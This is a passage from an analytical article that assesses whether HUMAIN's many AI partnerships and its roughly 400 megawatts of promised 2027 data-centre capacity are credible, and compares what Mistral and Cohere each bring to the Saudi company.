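A less flattering explanation is that HUMAIN announces more than it can deliver and that none of the partners is central to its plans. It announced the deals with Mistral, Microsoft and Together AI, along with the AMD products, within eight days. It is also preparing to list its shares, and having many well-known partners helps with that even if some of the deals lead to little. The hardware HUMAIN is known to have running is modest by comparison: the AMD system, an Nvidia cloud of undisclosed size and 1,024 Qualcomm chips, which Middle East AI News reported.

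Most of the rest isn't due until 2027, so it can't fairly be called late. Together AI expects 250 megawatts that year, Cohere at least 50, and the unnamed American customer in the October Nvidia plan another 50. Nebius would take up to 50 more in stages from the end of the year, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Together, HUMAIN's promises come to about 400 megawatts, nearly as much as the whole kingdom's data center capacity in early 2026.

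The total may count some capacity twice. The unnamed customer could be Together AI, or it could be xAI, whose first 50 megawatts were also to run on Nvidia chips. Even if the total were 50 megawatts lower, HUMAIN would have to build faster than it has shown it can.

This matters more to Mistral than HUMAIN's motives do. Mistral has no reserved capacity, so if HUMAIN falls behind, it will presumably supply companies with dates in their agreements first. Mistral could probably still get the few megawatts needed to serve some Saudi banks, but it looks unlikely to get a cluster large enough for training before 2028 unless another tenant drops out.

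The evidence partly fits both explanations. Working with several model developers is sensible and fairly cheap, so the overlap between Mistral and Cohere doesn't by itself suggest that either deal lacks substance. The data centre promises deserve more scepticism, because HUMAIN can't fulfil them by adding another partner.

### What Mistral offers that Cohere does not

Cohere already offers much of what HUMAIN wants from Mistral. Like Mistral, it lets customers run its models themselves, and it has developed models for particular languages and regions with Fujitsu in Japan and LG CNS in South Korea. Mistral has not named a Saudi customer, while Cohere's clients include the Saudi telecommunications group STC, according to Hemmadi.

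Cohere may be ahead of Mistral in voice. In the week of its HUMAIN deal, it released Transcribe Arabic, an open-source speech recognition model built to handle dialects and speakers who switch between Arabic and English. Mistral's Voxtral supports Arabic, but as one of 13 languages. Anyone can use Cohere's model, so HUMAIN would need Mistral for speech recognition in Saudi call centres only if the model they develop together were clearly better.

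Mistral's main advantages over Cohere are its industrial experience and its greater funding and computing capacity. It has worked with Airbus, BMW and EDF, which is relevant to the industrial operations of Aramco, HUMAIN's new co-owner. Mistral raised €3 billion in September alone, nearly twice what Cohere had raised in total by July, even before converting euros to dollars. It also runs its own training site near Paris, while Cohere has been renting capacity, including a 14-megawatt data centre in British Columbia. If HUMAIN wants a share in a very large model, Mistral is probably better able to train it.

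Cybersecurity is the clearest addition in the Mistral deal. Neither Cohere's agreement nor xAI's mentions a cybersecurity model. HUMAIN has a security tool in Humain One, called HUMAIN Eye, but it monitors AI systems for risks. A bank that wanted a model to help defend its whole network would need something else, which Mistral has said it will work on.
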